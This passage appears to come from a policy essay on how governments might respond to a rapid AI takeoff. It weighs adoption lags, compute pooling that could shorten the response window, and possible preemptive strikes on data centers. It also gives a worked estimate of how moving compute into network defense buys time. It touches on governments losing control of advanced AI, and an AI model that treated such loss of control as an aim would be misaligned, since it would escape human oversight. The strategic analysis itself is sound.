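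Governments may also adopt AI later than developers do. In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department's bureaucracy and purchasing rules slow its use of the leading company's models. Ord expects self-improving AI to speed up the development of new capabilities more than deliberation or society's response. Relying on AI also poses a safety problem, because a government worried about losing control of AI would have to use it to plan its response. Chan and colleagues favor bringing AI into policy work safely, which would also take preparation. AI could reduce recognition and decision time considerably, but a government should not count on this before trying it.

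### Redirection that shortens the window

A state can change the length of the window, which the test above treats as fixed. A government that pools several developers' computers for one project may hasten the takeoff it wants to manage. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling American computing would gain about a year of growth in the largest training runs. A state that did this to gain time for safety work could end up with less time.

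The effort could also alarm a rival. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which the United States is on track to reach superintelligence three months before China, and China considers attacking American data centers instead of accepting defeat. Chan and colleagues also mention the danger of preemptive action. They warn that a government could misuse powers meant to slow research by holding back every company except a favored one.

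Moving computers away from AI research should have the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues assume that when a company spends its money efficiently, each input's share of research spending indicates how much progress depends on it. Suppose that experiments account for 60 percent of that spending, a figure invented for this example, and a government moves 30 percent of their computing to network defense. Then

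remaining research effort = 0.7^0.6 ≈ 81 percent.

If progress slowed in proportion, work that would have taken 12 months would take almost 15, so the government would gain nearly three months as well as the defensive work. The gain could be smaller if researchers found ways to learn as much from fewer experiments, or if a foreign developer continued at full speed. Even so, a state that moves computing to defense has somewhat longer to act than one that pools it to build a better model.

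### Delays that both sides once shared

American factories in the 1940s had to produce enough weapons before Germany and Japan could win, and those countries also had to retool plants, train workers and find steel. The United States could take two years to convert its car industry partly because no enemy could double its air force in a month.

Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually needs years of manufacturing and construction. A government preparing a secure building could therefore fall behind a developer that only has to load new software. This is the most serious objection to taking reassurance from the wartime record, because lead times short enough to win that war might be far too long for a takeoff.

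An AI takeoff would face delays too, because developers still need chips, electricity and time for experiments. A rival state redirecting its own computers would face many of the same delays. Some responses are also software, and Chan and colleagues expect attacks and defenses in computer networks to speed up together, at least where both are largely digital. They are less hopeful about biology, where a virus spreads by itself but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. A state could use redirected computing to design the vaccine within days and still need many months to produce and distribute it.
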